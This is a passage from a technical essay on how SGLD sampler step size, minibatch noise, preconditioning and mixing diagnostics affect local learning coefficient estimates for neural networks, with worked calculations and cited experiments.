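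Cai tested the variance formula on the loss w², which has curvature 2, with exact gradients and nβ = 10,000. In the notation used here, the step size was 0.00001, or 5% of the limit, so the formula predicts an LLC estimate of ½ ÷ 0.95 = 0.5263. Five runs gave 0.5275 ± 0.0061, close to the prediction and well above the 0.5 a perfect sampler would give. At twice the step size, the prediction is 0.5556, and the runs gave 0.5549 ± 0.0040. Cai also estimated λ from the variance of the loss along the chain instead of its mean. The finite step inflates that estimate by the square of the same factor, and the results again matched the predictions, though less precisely.

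### The threshold of gradient descent

Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh at each step, so it is stable when η is below 2/h. When γ is negligible, the sampler multiplies the displacement by 1 − (εnβ/2)h and adds noise. This is noisy gradient descent with an effective learning rate of εnβ/2, so it is stable when εnβ/2 is below the same threshold, 2/h. In the three-direction example, the effective learning rate is 0.05 and the threshold is 2/10 = 0.2.

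This matters for trained networks because training tends to push the sharpness towards the threshold. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports experiments with full-batch gradient descent where the sharpness kept rising as long as it was below 2/η. This progressive sharpening was strong for standard architectures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs, but weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, it levels off there, in a regime called the edge of stability.

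On a purely quadratic loss, gradient descent would diverge at this point. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, attribute the lack of divergence to cubic terms in the loss. The loss u²v² illustrates this (own calculation). Near the point u = 0, v = v₀ on one arm of the cross, the curvature across the arm is 2v₀². A small change δ in v adds a cubic term, 2v₀u²δ, to the loss. If u starts to oscillate with growing amplitude, this term pushes v towards the centre of the cross, where the curvature across the arm is smaller, so the oscillation dies down.

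*Self-Stabilization* (2022) analyses this mechanism but assumes progressive sharpening instead of deriving it. Huang and Deng's review cites later work that derives both effects in a minimal model, though that model may be too simple to explain why real networks sharpen.

When full-batch gradient descent has brought a network to the edge of stability, the sharpness is about 2/η, so the sampler's largest stable step size is about 2η/nβ. With η = 0.01 and nβ = 30, that is roughly 0.0007 whatever the architecture or data (own calculation). Measuring it would only recover the learning rate, which the experimenter already knew. If two such networks had different largest stable step sizes, the first thing to check would be whether they were trained with different learning rates. The measurement is more informative when training stopped before the sharpness reached 2/η.

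Most networks train on minibatches, where the relation is looser. According to Huang and Deng, minibatch noise typically holds the sharpness below 2/η. The sampler's step size limit should then be higher than 2η/nβ, so an effective learning rate below the one used in training is a reasonable starting point for a sweep, though it doesn't guarantee stability. *Self-Stabilization* lists the right notion of stability for minibatch training as an open question.

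The limit also depends on how the network represents its function. A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes the same function at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1, and the loss (uv − 1)² is zero at both points. The sharpness is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second, so the step-size limit is fifty times smaller at the second (own calculation). The learning coefficient is ½ at both. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights entering a unit by a positive factor and dividing the weights leaving it by the same factor also leaves the function unchanged, so a low limit can reflect unbalanced weights rather than a more sensitive function.

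### Curvature that changes with distance

The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum. With γ = 1, the quadratic formula would put the step-size limit at 4. But the gradient is 4w³, so without the pull and the noise each step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβw². The displacement grows if

w² > 1/(εnβ).

Stability now depends on the chain's position. At nβ = 1000 and ε = 0.0001, the threshold is the displacement of about 3.2 mentioned earlier, far out of the chain's reach. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.32, about three times the typical noise in one step, and a chain will normally cross it within a thousand steps. A run of a few thousand steps would probably stay stable at ε = 0.005 but not at ε = 0.01 (own calculation).

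Converting that practical limit with the quadratic formula would give a curvature of 0.4 to 0.8, although the Hessian at the minimum is zero. That estimate describes the region the chain visits, since w⁴ has that much curvature at displacements of 0.18 to 0.26, about two standard deviations from the minimum.

That region shrinks as nβ rises, so repeating the measurement at another inverse temperature can help. Multiplying nβ by 100 lowers the limit by a factor of 100 for w², but lowers the practical limit by a factor of only 10 for w⁴, where the chain's behaviour depends on ε and nβ only through ε√(nβ) (own calculation). In a network with a single sharp quadratic direction, however, that direction would set the limit at both temperatures, and the measurements would not reveal the difference.

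For the loss u²v², the curvature across an arm is 2v² at distance v from the centre, so the chain is unstable wherever v² exceeds 2/(εnβ). Cai ran the sampler on this loss at a range of step sizes, with nβ = 10,000 and a pull that would by itself give each weight a standard deviation of 2. At the largest step size, equivalent to ε = 0.0002, the arms were unstable beyond a distance of 1 (own calculation). Cai labelled this setting "numerical divergence", yet the LLC estimate from the average loss was an unremarkable 0.57 ± 0.14, while the estimate from the variance of the loss was 9.4 ± 17.1.

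A likely reason is the same mechanism that keeps gradient descent at the edge of stability. When the chain moves too far along an arm, it starts to oscillate across the arm, which pushes it back towards the centre. The loss has occasional bursts but doesn't grow indefinitely, and the bursts raise its variance far more than its mean. On a degenerate loss, a finite average is therefore weak evidence that the step size was safe.

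### Theorems about divergence

For losses like w⁴, no step size is safe forever. In 1996 Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie found a class of distributions on which the full-gradient chain fails to converge. As Hitchcock and Hoogland recount, the log density of each is a polynomial with degenerate critical points. Mattingly, Stuart and Higham, in *Ergodicity For SDEs and Approximations*, gave a concrete example, a point that moves according to

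dx = −x³ dt + dB.

This is Langevin dynamics for the loss w⁴ at nβ = ½. In continuous time it converges quickly to the correct distribution. They proved that for any step size Δ and any starting point, the discrete version has a positive probability of exceeding 2ᵏ/√Δ in size at every step k.

The proof starts with one very large random kick that takes the chain past 2/√Δ. From there, the gradient term alone at least triples the displacement at each step, and the noise is very unlikely to reduce that growth to less than a doubling. Since this can happen from anywhere, an infinitely long chain eventually escapes and has no stationary distribution.

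Mattingly and colleagues also showed that standard methods avoid this problem at small enough step sizes if the gradient is globally Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change has a fixed upper bound everywhere, and the exact dynamics satisfy some further conditions. For certain other losses, implicit methods work. These use the gradient at the point where the step ends instead of where it starts, so they require solving an equation at every step, which would take a lot of computation for a large network.

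Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, proved that for a large class of equations whose coefficients grow faster than linearly, the mean-square error of the discrete approximation at a fixed time goes to infinity as the step size shrinks. The loss w⁴ shows how this can happen. Far past the threshold, each step roughly cubes the displacement, apart from a constant factor. Smaller steps make an escape much rarer, but they also fit more of these cubings into the same time. A few extremely large escapes dominate the average over all possible chains, while nearly every individual chain looks normal.

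These results apply to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by N weight matrices in turn, so the output is a polynomial of degree N in the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the squared-error loss of such a network on a regression task has degree 2N with probability one. The gradient is linear for a one-layer network, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but it grows faster than linearly with two or more layers, so the usual convergence proofs no longer apply. Along a typical direction far from the minimum, doubling every weight multiplies the curvature by 4 in a two-layer network and by about 260,000 in a ten-layer one (own calculation).

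The theorems concern infinitely long chains or averages over all possible chains, so they don't imply that a short run from a minimum will fail. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers still recover useful local information from deep linear networks. For these losses, the limit has to be defined as the largest ε at which a chain of stated length usually stays bounded, because the theorems rule out a definition that requires the chain to stay bounded forever.

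### The acceptance rate as an earlier warning

Divergence is a late sign of trouble, since the variance in the sharpest direction has already doubled at half the limit. A standard correction, the Metropolis test, can detect the problem earlier. After a step from w to w′, it calculates

log ratio = log q(w | w′) − log q(w′ | w) + U(w) − U(w′),

where U is nβ × loss plus the localization term and q(w′ | w) is the probability density of a step from w to w′. The acceptance probability is the exponential of this number, or 1 if the number is positive. A full Metropolis sampler would reject steps at random according to this probability, and this would remove the bias from the finite step size. The DevInterp library, from the research organisation Timaeus, can instead record the probability along an SGLD chain without rejecting anything.

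On a quadratic loss with full gradients, the log ratio simplifies to (εk²/8) × (w² − w′²). Once the chain has settled, the average acceptance probability for one direction is 0.98 at a tenth of the stability limit, 0.92 at a quarter, 0.82 at half and 0.64 at nine tenths (own calculation). The average never falls below one half, because steps towards the minimum have an acceptance probability of 1 and are as common as steps away from it. A rate of 0.6 is therefore a bad sign here, though it might be acceptable in a sampler that rejects steps.

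The log acceptance ratios add up across directions. If the step size is a tenth of the stability limit in each of a thousand directions, the acceptance rate is about 0.66, although the variance in each direction is only 11% too large (own calculation). The acceptance rate therefore measures the total discretization error, while divergence depends only on the sharpest direction. A network with many moderately sharp directions and one with a single very sharp direction could have the same acceptance rate but very different stability limits.

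Minibatch noise can make the rate useless. The formula multiplies the difference between two losses by nβ, so if each loss comes from a different batch, it also multiplies the batch noise. At nβ = 1000, a standard deviation of 0.01 in the batch loss brings the rate close to one half at any step size (own calculation). Evaluating both positions on the same large batch avoids most of this problem. The test also works only if the two positions are consecutive steps of the chain.

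A related sampler has a built-in version of the test. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, studied a method that, unlike SGLD, would conserve a quantity called energy if its motion were computed exactly. Any change in energy during a step is therefore numerical error, and the method uses the variance of these changes to choose the step size automatically.

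### Minibatch noise and heavy tails

If minibatch noise has the same strength everywhere, it widens the chain on a quadratic loss without affecting r, so the step-size limit stays at 4/k. But batches usually differ in curvature too, and this makes the noise grow with distance from the minimum. Let ρ be the standard deviation of k across batches divided by its mean. The variance then stays finite only if

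ε < (4/k) × 1/(1 + ρ²).

With ρ = 0.5 the limit is 20% lower, and the usual conversion would overstate the sharpness by 25%. Just above this limit, the chain has long quiet stretches interrupted by large spikes. Its variance is infinite, but the chain itself does not diverge (own calculation).

In an experiment by Mensch and colleagues, stability depended strongly on batch size. They sampled a logistic regression model of breast cancer data, with step sizes that shrank during each run, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the samples and a reference distribution (zero means a perfect match). At their largest initial step size, SGLD gave an infinite divergence with batches of one or two examples, 27 with batches of four and 3.5 with batches of 64. The model, data and step sizes were the same throughout, so the failures at the smallest batches are weak evidence about the sharpness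 of the loss.

Rare but very large gradient errors are a more serious problem. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) sampled a two-dimensional target whose gradient is globally Lipschitz. The chain converged with exact gradients but diverged at the same step size when the gradient noise had infinite variance, even though each update averaged 16 noisy gradients. Replacing the plain average with an estimator that limits the influence of extreme values made the chain behave almost as it had with exact gradients.

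Real networks show some of the same features. When Sahin and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of weights added to the language model Qwen3-4B, using batches of four, the sizes of the gradient errors looked like draws from a distribution with infinite variance. Their average size also grew with distance from the final weights. Infinite variance can only be an approximation here, because at any fixed weights the 4,957 training examples give a finite set of finite gradients. But over a few thousand steps, an error may still be large enough to make the chain diverge. It is therefore worth repeating the run at the same ε with much larger batches before attributing divergence to sharpness.

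Clipping, which caps the gradient's contribution to each step, prevents most of these failures. In the clipped version of SGLD that Mensch and colleagues tested, the gradient can't move any weight by more than the typical size of the injected noise in a single step. On a quadratic loss with one weight, a chain clipped this way stays bounded at any step size (own calculation), so there is no largest stable step size from which to calculate the sharpness.

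### Preconditioned samplers

Under RMSProp-SGLD, each weight has its own step size, ε/(√v + s), where v is the running average of the squared gradient. If v stays fixed, the stability condition involves the curvature in the rescaled weights. In the three-direction example, k/(√v + s) replaces k.

The rescaling changes how the limit depends on sharpness. Suppose again that the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model fits the data distribution exactly, so that the variance of a single example's gradient equals the curvature. Then √v is roughly proportional to √h, and so is the rescaled curvature when s is negligible. A network a hundred times sharper would therefore have a limit only ten times lower. When s is much larger than √v, the limit is again inversely proportional to h (own calculation). A real network may have weights in both regimes, in which case no single formula converts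 the limit to sharpness.

In practice v does not stay fixed. If a weight starts to oscillate, its gradients grow, v rises, and the step size falls. In standard RMSProp, the average includes the current gradient with weight 1 − α, where α is the averaging rate. The loss gradient therefore cannot move a weight by more than εnβ/(2√(1 − α)) in one step, however steep the loss is. For α = 0.99 this maximum is 5εnβ (own calculation). A sharp direction may then produce a wide but bounded oscillation where a plain sampler would diverge. The varying step size also introduces a bias. Sommer and colleagues note that a rescaling that depends on position strictly needs a correction term, which large-scale samplers usually leave out.

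The pull towards w* does not enter v, so nothing comparable restrains it. On the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, Wang and colleagues used γ = 50,000 and s = 0.1. For weights with negligible gradients, the pull alone would make the chain unstable at about ε = 0.000008, 80 times the ε they used (own calculation). Raising ε on that model until the chain diverged might therefore measure the sampler's settings, γ and s, instead of the sharpness of the loss.

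## What slow mixing says about flat directions

The sharpest direction sets the largest stable step size, and a chain takes longest to settle along the flattest directions. Slow mixing can therefore be a sign of flat or degenerate directions, but a barrier between two minima or a needlessly small step size also slows a chain down.

### Relaxation time

Since each step on a quadratic loss multiplies the displacement by r = 1 − εk/2, with k = nβh + γ, the correlation between two positions t steps apart is r^t. It falls to 1/e, or about 37%, after

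relaxation time = −1/ln|r| ≈ 2/(εk) steps.

The approximation holds when εk is small. In the three-direction example, the relaxation times are about 1.4 steps in the sharp direction, 200 in the flat one and 20,000 in the degenerate one (own calculation). The approximate formula would give 2 steps for the sharp direction, because εk is not small there.

Since 1/k is the variance of the local posterior, the relaxation time is about 2s²/ε, where s is the posterior's standard deviation. A random walk with steps of size √ε takes about s²/ε steps to travel a distance s. A flat direction mixes slowly because the posterior is wide there and the chain crosses it in small random steps.

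Solving for the curvature gives h = (2/(ε × relaxation time) − γ)/nβ. A measured time of 198 steps gives h = 0.1, the correct value for the flat direction. For the degenerate direction, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a 10% error in the measured time shifts h by about 0.0001 (own calculation). The pull γ limits how small a curvature one can measure, even with a very long chain.

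Raising the step size ε shortens every relaxation time, but the sharpest direction limits how far ε can be raised. Heber, Trst'anová and Leimkuhler (2020), in *Posterior sampling strategies based on discretized stochastic differential equations*, describe this limit as the main obstacle to exploring a badly scaled landscape. If ε is a fraction f of the limit, a direction with precision k relaxes in about K/(2fk) steps, where K is the precision of the sharpest direction. At a quarter of the limit, this is about 2K/k steps (own calculation). A long relaxation time at a well-chosen step size therefore indicates a wide range of curvatures. Calculating the curvature itself also requires ε, nβ and γ.

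### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Heber and colleagues measure the correlation between successive draws with the integrated autocorrelation time, which is 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at all lags. The variance of an average over N draws is approximately the variance of a single draw multiplied by this time and divided by N, so the effective sample size is N divided by the autocorrelation time.

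On a quadratic loss, the autocorrelation time of a weight is (1 + r)/(1 − r), about twice its relaxation time. The loss depends on the squared displacement, whose correlations decay twice as fast. The table gives the values for the three-direction example, assuming 10,000 recorded steps from a chain that has settled (own calculation).

| Quantity | Autocorrelation time in steps | Effective sample size |
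|---|---|---|
| Weight in the sharp direction | 3 | 3,300 |
| Weight in the flat direction | 395 | 25 |
| Weight in the degenerate direction | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 72 | 140 |

A value of 0.25 means the chain is too short to produce even one independent draw of the degenerate weight. The same chain would estimate the LLC with a standard error of about 0.1.

Long autocorrelation times also occur in trained networks. Heber and colleagues sampled a single-layer network that distinguishes handwritten sevens from nines and found autocorrelation times on the order of 10,000 steps in its slowest directions. Rescaling the motion with the covariance of eight parallel chains shortened the longest time by up to a factor of four. Their sampler gives the weights momentum, so the step counts do not apply to SGLD.

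### When the loss settles before the weights

The degenerate weight in the three-direction example keeps wandering after the loss has settled, and the same can happen when every weight affects the loss. Consider a chain on the loss u²v², at distance v along one arm of the cross and far from the centre. The curvature across the arm is 2v², and the chain's spread across the arm is narrower where the curvature is higher, which keeps the average excess loss at 1/(2nβ) for any v (own calculation). The chain can therefore move from v = 0.5 to v = 1, where the curvature is four times as high, without changing the average of the loss trace.

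Detecting such movement requires a record of the weights. The squared distance from w* is a convenient summary. On a quadratic loss with small steps, its expected increase at step t is

ε × the sum of exp(−εkt) over all directions.

Dividing the increase by ε gives a rough count of the directions in which the chain is still spreading freely, which are those with k below about 1/(εt). In the three-direction example, this count is 1.6 at step 50 and 0.9 at step 1,000, when only the degenerate direction is still spreading freely (own calculation). In a large network, one chain may give a fairly smooth curve because the sum includes so many directions, but minibatch noise has to be small or it will add to the growth.

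Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, made similar measurements on small networks during training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The weights at first moved away from their starting point faster than a random walk would, and later more slowly. The paper models the late stage as diffusion through a porous medium, with an exponent that depends on the local learning coefficient. If a sampler's distance from its starting point grows more slowly than a random walk's, that is weak evidence of degeneracy, because the same slowdown occurs on an ordinary quadratic loss as one direction after another reaches its full spread.

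Heber and colleagues looked for the flat directions directly by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to a sampler's positions on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The leading components should point along the flattest directions. The variances of most components were at least three or four orders of magnitude below the largest, and three runs with different random seeds agreed to within about 1%. The method works only if the chain has mixed. Carroll and colleagues note in their analysis of training trajectories that the principal components of a pure random walk are smooth waves in time. An unmixed chain can therefore produce components that look orderly but carry little information about the loss.

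### The smallest curvature a chain can detect

A chain of T steps cannot reveal a restoring force that takes much longer than T steps to act. Setting the relaxation time equal to T and ignoring the pull gives a rough threshold for the curvature:

smallest detectable curvature ≈ 2/(εnβT).

The threshold is about 0.3 with the settings Carroll and colleagues used for their regression transformers (ε = 0.00005, nβ = 30 and 4,000 steps). The table compares directions above and below this threshold for a quadratic loss with γ = 0.01. The last column gives each direction's average contribution to the LLC estimate over the 1,500 steps they kept (own calculation).

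| Curvature | Relaxation time in steps | Standard deviation after 4,000 steps | Standard deviation of the local posterior | Contribution to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 130,000 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 4,000,000 | 0.45 | 10 | 0 |

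The chain spreads almost equally far in the last three rows, although the posterior widths differ by a factor of 17. The variance estimated from the final positions of eight chains has a relative error of about 50%, which is too large to distinguish a curvature of 0.1 from zero. Averaging over many similar directions would reduce this error, but it would show only their average behaviour.

The pull has little effect in a run this short, and even less if the extra factor of ½ in Carroll and colleagues' printed update rule is taken literally. The pull's threshold, γ/nβ, is 0.0003, a thousand times lower than the threshold set by the length of the chain. The region explored in flat directions therefore depends on ε and the number of steps, and a report that gives only nβ and γ does not specify that region.

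Cai distinguishes what a finite path measures from what a fully mixed chain would approach. For the settings above, the finite-path LLC estimate is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above 0.3, plus smaller contributions from flatter ones. It is still reasonable to compare two networks by this estimate if their chains have the same settings. Calling it the local learning coefficient also requires assuming that few directions have small but positive curvature.

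The sampler can fail completely on very flat parts of a network. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) restricted SGLD to one "dead" unit in a small network and found no setting that gave a usable estimate, because the results were negative. The same method gave 147 ± 2 when restricted to the whole feed-forward block. Slow mixing alone would make the single-unit estimate too small, but at a true minimum it would not make it negative. Some other problem must have contributed, such as noise in the loss or a nearby point with lower loss.

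### The convergence diagnostics of Carroll and colleagues

Carroll and colleagues checked their chains with three statistics. One of these, the Geweke diagnostic, compares the average over the first 10% of the recorded draws with the average over the last 50%, and divides the difference by its standard error. Values between −2 and 2 usually indicate that the burn-in was long enough. Most of their chains had values well outside this range.

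Carroll and colleagues attributed the extreme Geweke values to the test's sensitivity to tiny trends when the draws cluster tightly. They introduced the relative percentage difference, which divides the same difference used in the Geweke test by the overall average instead of by the standard error. It was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22. The exceptions were mostly checkpoints where the traces also looked unsettled, and they decided to disregard the extreme Geweke values.

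Part of this reasoning is sound. With enough draws, a significance test will detect a trend too small to matter. The test can also give a false positive if its standard error is calculated as if successive draws were independent. In the three-direction example, the autocorrelation time is 72, so that standard error would be too small by a factor of √72, and a long, fully settled loss trace would typically give Geweke values of about 8 in size (own calculation).

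But the error in the LLC estimate can be large even when the percentage is small. If the denominator is the average loss, it includes the loss at w*, which the LLC formula subtracts to get the excess loss. When the excess loss is a tenth of the total, a 1% change in the average loss changes the LLC estimate by 10%. Dividing by the average excess loss instead would avoid this.

A flat trace also reveals little about directions in which the chains have barely begun to spread. Suppose that a network has a hundred directions with curvature 0.001. At the settings above, they would raise the LLC estimate by only about 0.08 between the two parts of the trace that the diagnostics compare, whereas with a perfect sampler they would contribute 37.5 to the estimate (own calculation). So the relative difference supports the conclusion that running the chains somewhat longer would have changed most of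 the estimates only slightly, but it does not show that the chains had mixed. The Geweke values were probably correct about mixing, since no 4,000-step chain could have reached its stationary distribution in the flattest directions.

The third statistic, Gelman–Rubin, compares independent chains. Let W be the average variance within a chain and A the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains the statistic is approximately

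√(1 + A/W).

The statistic approaches 1 as the chains' averages agree. Carroll and colleagues cite 1.1 or 1.2 as the usual upper limits. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, interprets 1.2 to mean that intervals computed from the chains might be about 20% wider than they would be after full convergence. Its worked example starts four chains at widely separated points, so the statistic is large until all four reach the same region.

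The test is weaker for LLC estimation because all chains start at w*. *Learning on-the-fly quasi-stationarity diagnostics from low-dimensional surrogates* (2026) warns that a common starting state can force the statistic close to 1 at short times, which it calls spurious convergence. The loss of a large network is especially prone to this. If the chains are still spreading along thousands of slow directions, the loss rises along nearly the same curve in every chain. This shared rise increases W but not A, so the statistic stays near 1 although no chain has settled.

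The same statistic would work much better if applied to the weights. For the chains of Carroll and colleagues, it would be about 3.6 for the displacement along a degenerate direction. It would fall below 1.1 in a given direction only if the recorded part of the run lasted at least about ten relaxation times, which at their settings requires a curvature of about 9 or more (own calculation). Recording the displacement along a few dozen fixed directions would thus show which of them had mixed, with almost no extra computation.

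### Barriers between minima

A chain can also mix slowly because it has to climb over higher loss to reach part of the posterior. Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures*, compare how mixing time depends on temperature in three kinds of landscape. Converted to the update rule used here, their results are as follows:

- With a single strongly convex minimum, the number of steps is proportional to 1/(εnβ).
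- With a connected valley of minima, the number of steps is at most proportional to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and does not grow as a power of nβ.
- With separate minima, the number of steps grows exponentially with nβ.

The second result, the new one, applies to a smooth, closed valley, such as a circle, and the shape of the valley sets the rate. A chain needs about 2R²/ε steps to relax around a circular valley of radius R, which is 20,000 steps for R = 1 and ε = 0.0001 (own calculation). The theorem requires the loss to rise at least quadratically away from the valley and excludes valleys that cross, so it does not cover u²v².

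For separate minima, the standard estimate comes from the theory of chemical reactions. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, apply it to SGLD with negligible minibatch noise. For one weight and small steps, the average time to cross a barrier of height ΔL is

4π/(εnβ√(h × b)) × exp(nβΔL) steps,

where h is the curvature at the minimum and b is the size of the negative curvature at the top of the barrier. With nβ = 1000, ε = 0.0001, h = b = 1 and ΔL = 0.01, this is about 2.8 million steps. Halving nβ reduces it to about 37,000 (own calculation).

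The escape rate depends far more on the barrier's height than on the sharpness of the minimum, which enters the formula only through a square root. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, escape rates from minima of a ten-dimensional test function and of small networks followed the predicted dependence on sharpness and noise strength. With several weights, the formula contains the determinant of the Hessian at the minimum, so it fails at a degenerate minimum, where the determinant is zero.

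### Why SGD can get stuck where the sampler does not

A sampler may not behave as training does, because the noise is different. The sampler's injected noise has the same strength in every direction, whereas ordinary SGD has only minibatch noise, which tends to be strongest in sharp directions near a minimum. On a three-layer network trained to classify handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the Hessian and those of the gradient-noise covariance.

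As a result, sharpness affects escape times much more in SGD. In the formula of Xie and colleagues, the exponent contains the reciprocal of the curvature along the escape path, so SGD leaves a sharp minimum exponentially faster than a flat one with the same barrier. *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime* (Ibayashi and Imaizumi, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that SGD has settled into a stationary distribution, but its exponent contains the reciprocal of the square root of the sharpness. For a quadratic loss with one weight and a noise variance proportional to its curvature, the exponent contains the reciprocal itself, as in Xie and colleagues' formula (own calculation). When the noise is equally strong in all directions, the exponent in both papers depends on the height of the barrier and not on sharpness.

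In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) tested these ideas on losses with one or two weights. In the first experiment, a barrier separated a sharp minimum, with positive curvature, from a degenerate one. When the learning rate and the sharpness were high enough, nearly every run moved from the sharp minimum to the degenerate one, and the fraction still at the sharp minimum fell exponentially with time. Moving the minima further apart raised the barrier but also made the sharp minimum sharper, and runs escaped it more easily. Batch size had a smaller effect. When both minima were degenerate, no run crossed the barrier during the simulation, even from the less degenerate minimum.

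The experiments with two weights had no barrier. Both losses were zero along a line, with a more degenerate point at the origin. The first loss rose quadratically away from the line. Minibatch noise pushed the weights off the line, where the gradient had a component towards the origin, so the runs zigzagged to the origin. In the second case, the model's output depended on the square of the distance from the line, so the loss rose as the fourth power of that distance. The runs stopped near the line, and their distance from the origin stayed constant.

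Corlouer attributes this to gradient noise vanishing along degenerate directions. He derives the result for models that are linear in the input data, and acknowledges that low-dimensional examples are far from real networks. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes a related effect in networks, where SGD cannot leave certain sets of weights that correspond to simpler subnetworks. The loss u²v² has such a point at u = v = 0. The gradient there is zero for every minibatch, so SGD never moves, whereas SGLD moves away at the first step.

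A training run may stall because the landscape is degenerate, but a sampler keeps spreading along a degenerate direction, reaching a distance of about √(εt) after t steps. If a sampler's weight hardly moves, the direction is steep, the pull is strong or the step size is small. Wide excursions distinguish slow mixing caused by flatness from slow mixing caused by a barrier, which keeps the sampler in one narrow region for long periods.

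### Finding the cause of slow mixing

Changing one setting at a time can separate the possible causes of slow mixing. The table shows how each change affects the relaxation time in steps, starting from nβ = 1000, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, with the barrier from the example above (own calculation).

| Cause | Halve nβ | Raise γ from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of 0.1 | doubles | falls by about 8% |
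| Loss w⁴ | rises by about 40% | falls by about 10% |
| Loss exactly level | no change | falls to a tenth |
| Barrier of height 0.01 | falls to about 1/75 | rises by about 25% |

Lowering nβ is the most informative test for a barrier because it speeds up crossing but slows relaxation in a curved direction. It also keeps the step size further below its stability limit, whereas raising nβ could make the chain unstable. But a lower nβ lets the chain explore a wider region, where the curvature may be different.

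The second row shows that a degenerate direction does not always mix slowly. On the loss w⁴, a chain at the starting settings relaxes in about 230 steps, almost as fast as in the flat direction with curvature 0.1 (own calculation). Distinguishing the two requires relaxation times at more than one value of nβ, because the time is proportional to 1/(nβ) for a quadratic loss and to 1/√(nβ) for w⁴.

Raising γ identifies directions in which the loss is flat or nearly flat, because the relaxation time in those directions depends only on the pull. A strong pull can also make flat directions mix quickly. On the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, Wang and colleagues used a pull so strong that weights with negligible gradients relaxed in about 40 steps (own calculation), so fast mixing there would not be evidence of curvature.

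Raising ε tests whether the step is too small. For small steps, every relaxation time is proportional to 1/ε, whatever the landscape. If ε is a hundredth of the step-size limit, raising it to a quarter of the limit shortens all the times by a factor of about 25. Directions that are still slow afterwards are slow because of the loss or the pull. Very close to the limit, the sharpest direction also becomes slow, but it is easy to recognise because its displacement changes sign at almost every step.

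The last test starts some chains away from w*, on both sides along a slow direction, but keeps the pull centred on w* so that every chain has the same target distribution. If the direction is only flat, the chains overlap after a few relaxation times. If a barrier separates them, they stay apart and may settle at different losses. A displaced start also makes the relaxation time easier to measure. In the flat direction of the three-direction example, a chain that starts ten standard deviations from the minimum covers 63% of the distance back in about 200 steps, which is clearly visible above the noise in a single run (own calculation). In a real network, a displacement this large may leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds, so it is best to repeat the measurement from a smaller distance.

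## What steady drift says about the starting point

A chain that has not finished mixing may also drift. It moves downhill if w* was not a minimum, diffuses freely along directions in which the loss barely changes, and tends to move towards parts of a valley that contain more low-loss volume. Only the downhill drift means that w* was a bad place to start an LLC estimate.

### Descent from a slope

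Cai works out the extreme case, a loss with no curvature at all. Let g be the gradient at w* and x the displacement from w*, so that the loss is its value at w* plus g·x. The local posterior is then proportional to

exp( −nβ × g·x − (γ/2) × |x|² ).

Completing the square turns this into a bell curve with variance 1/γ in every direction and its centre at x = −nβg/γ. The average loss is therefore below the loss at w* by nβ|g|²/γ, and multiplying by nβ gives

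LLC estimate = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ.

The variance of the loss is |g|²/γ. The alternative estimator, which multiplies this variance by (nβ)², gives the same number with a positive sign.

The true λ cannot be negative, because the volume of low-loss weights cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks. A clearly negative estimate, such as those Cai found early in training digit classifiers, therefore indicates a slope or a lower region nearby rather than an unusually degenerate minimum. A positive estimate does not rule out a slope, because the slope may have cancelled only part of the contribution from curvature.

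Where the loss also curves, the chain soon reaches the bottom and stops, so the slope matters less. From Cai's general formula, a slope g in a direction of curvature h changes the estimate by

−(nβ)²g² × (k + γ)/(2k²), where k = nβh + γ.

In the three-direction example, a slope of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 1 in the degenerate direction, by 0.005 in the flat one and by 0.00005 in the sharp one (own calculation). So a gradient too small to matter for training can cancel the whole estimate if it points along a degenerate direction.

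The loss may rise before it falls. With a slope of 0.01 in the degenerate direction, the loss rises as the other two directions spread out. It returns to its starting value after about 220 steps and keeps falling for tens of thousands more, until the estimate is about −99 (own calculation).

A short run shows only a small part of how far a slope can lower the estimate. With the settings used by Carroll and colleagues, a slope of 0.1 on a linear loss would lower the estimate by 900 in a fully mixed chain, but by only about 0.7 in their 4,000 steps (own calculation). Running the chain longer would make the estimate more negative without making it more accurate.

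### When the sampler trains the model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, observed descent in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They sampled around four checkpoints, varying either all the weights or only those in one of five components. The loss measured how well the model predicted closing brackets in nested sequences. With γ = 100, nβ = 636 or 1,700 and chains of 160 steps, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. At the smaller of the two step sizes, the median estimate was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700.

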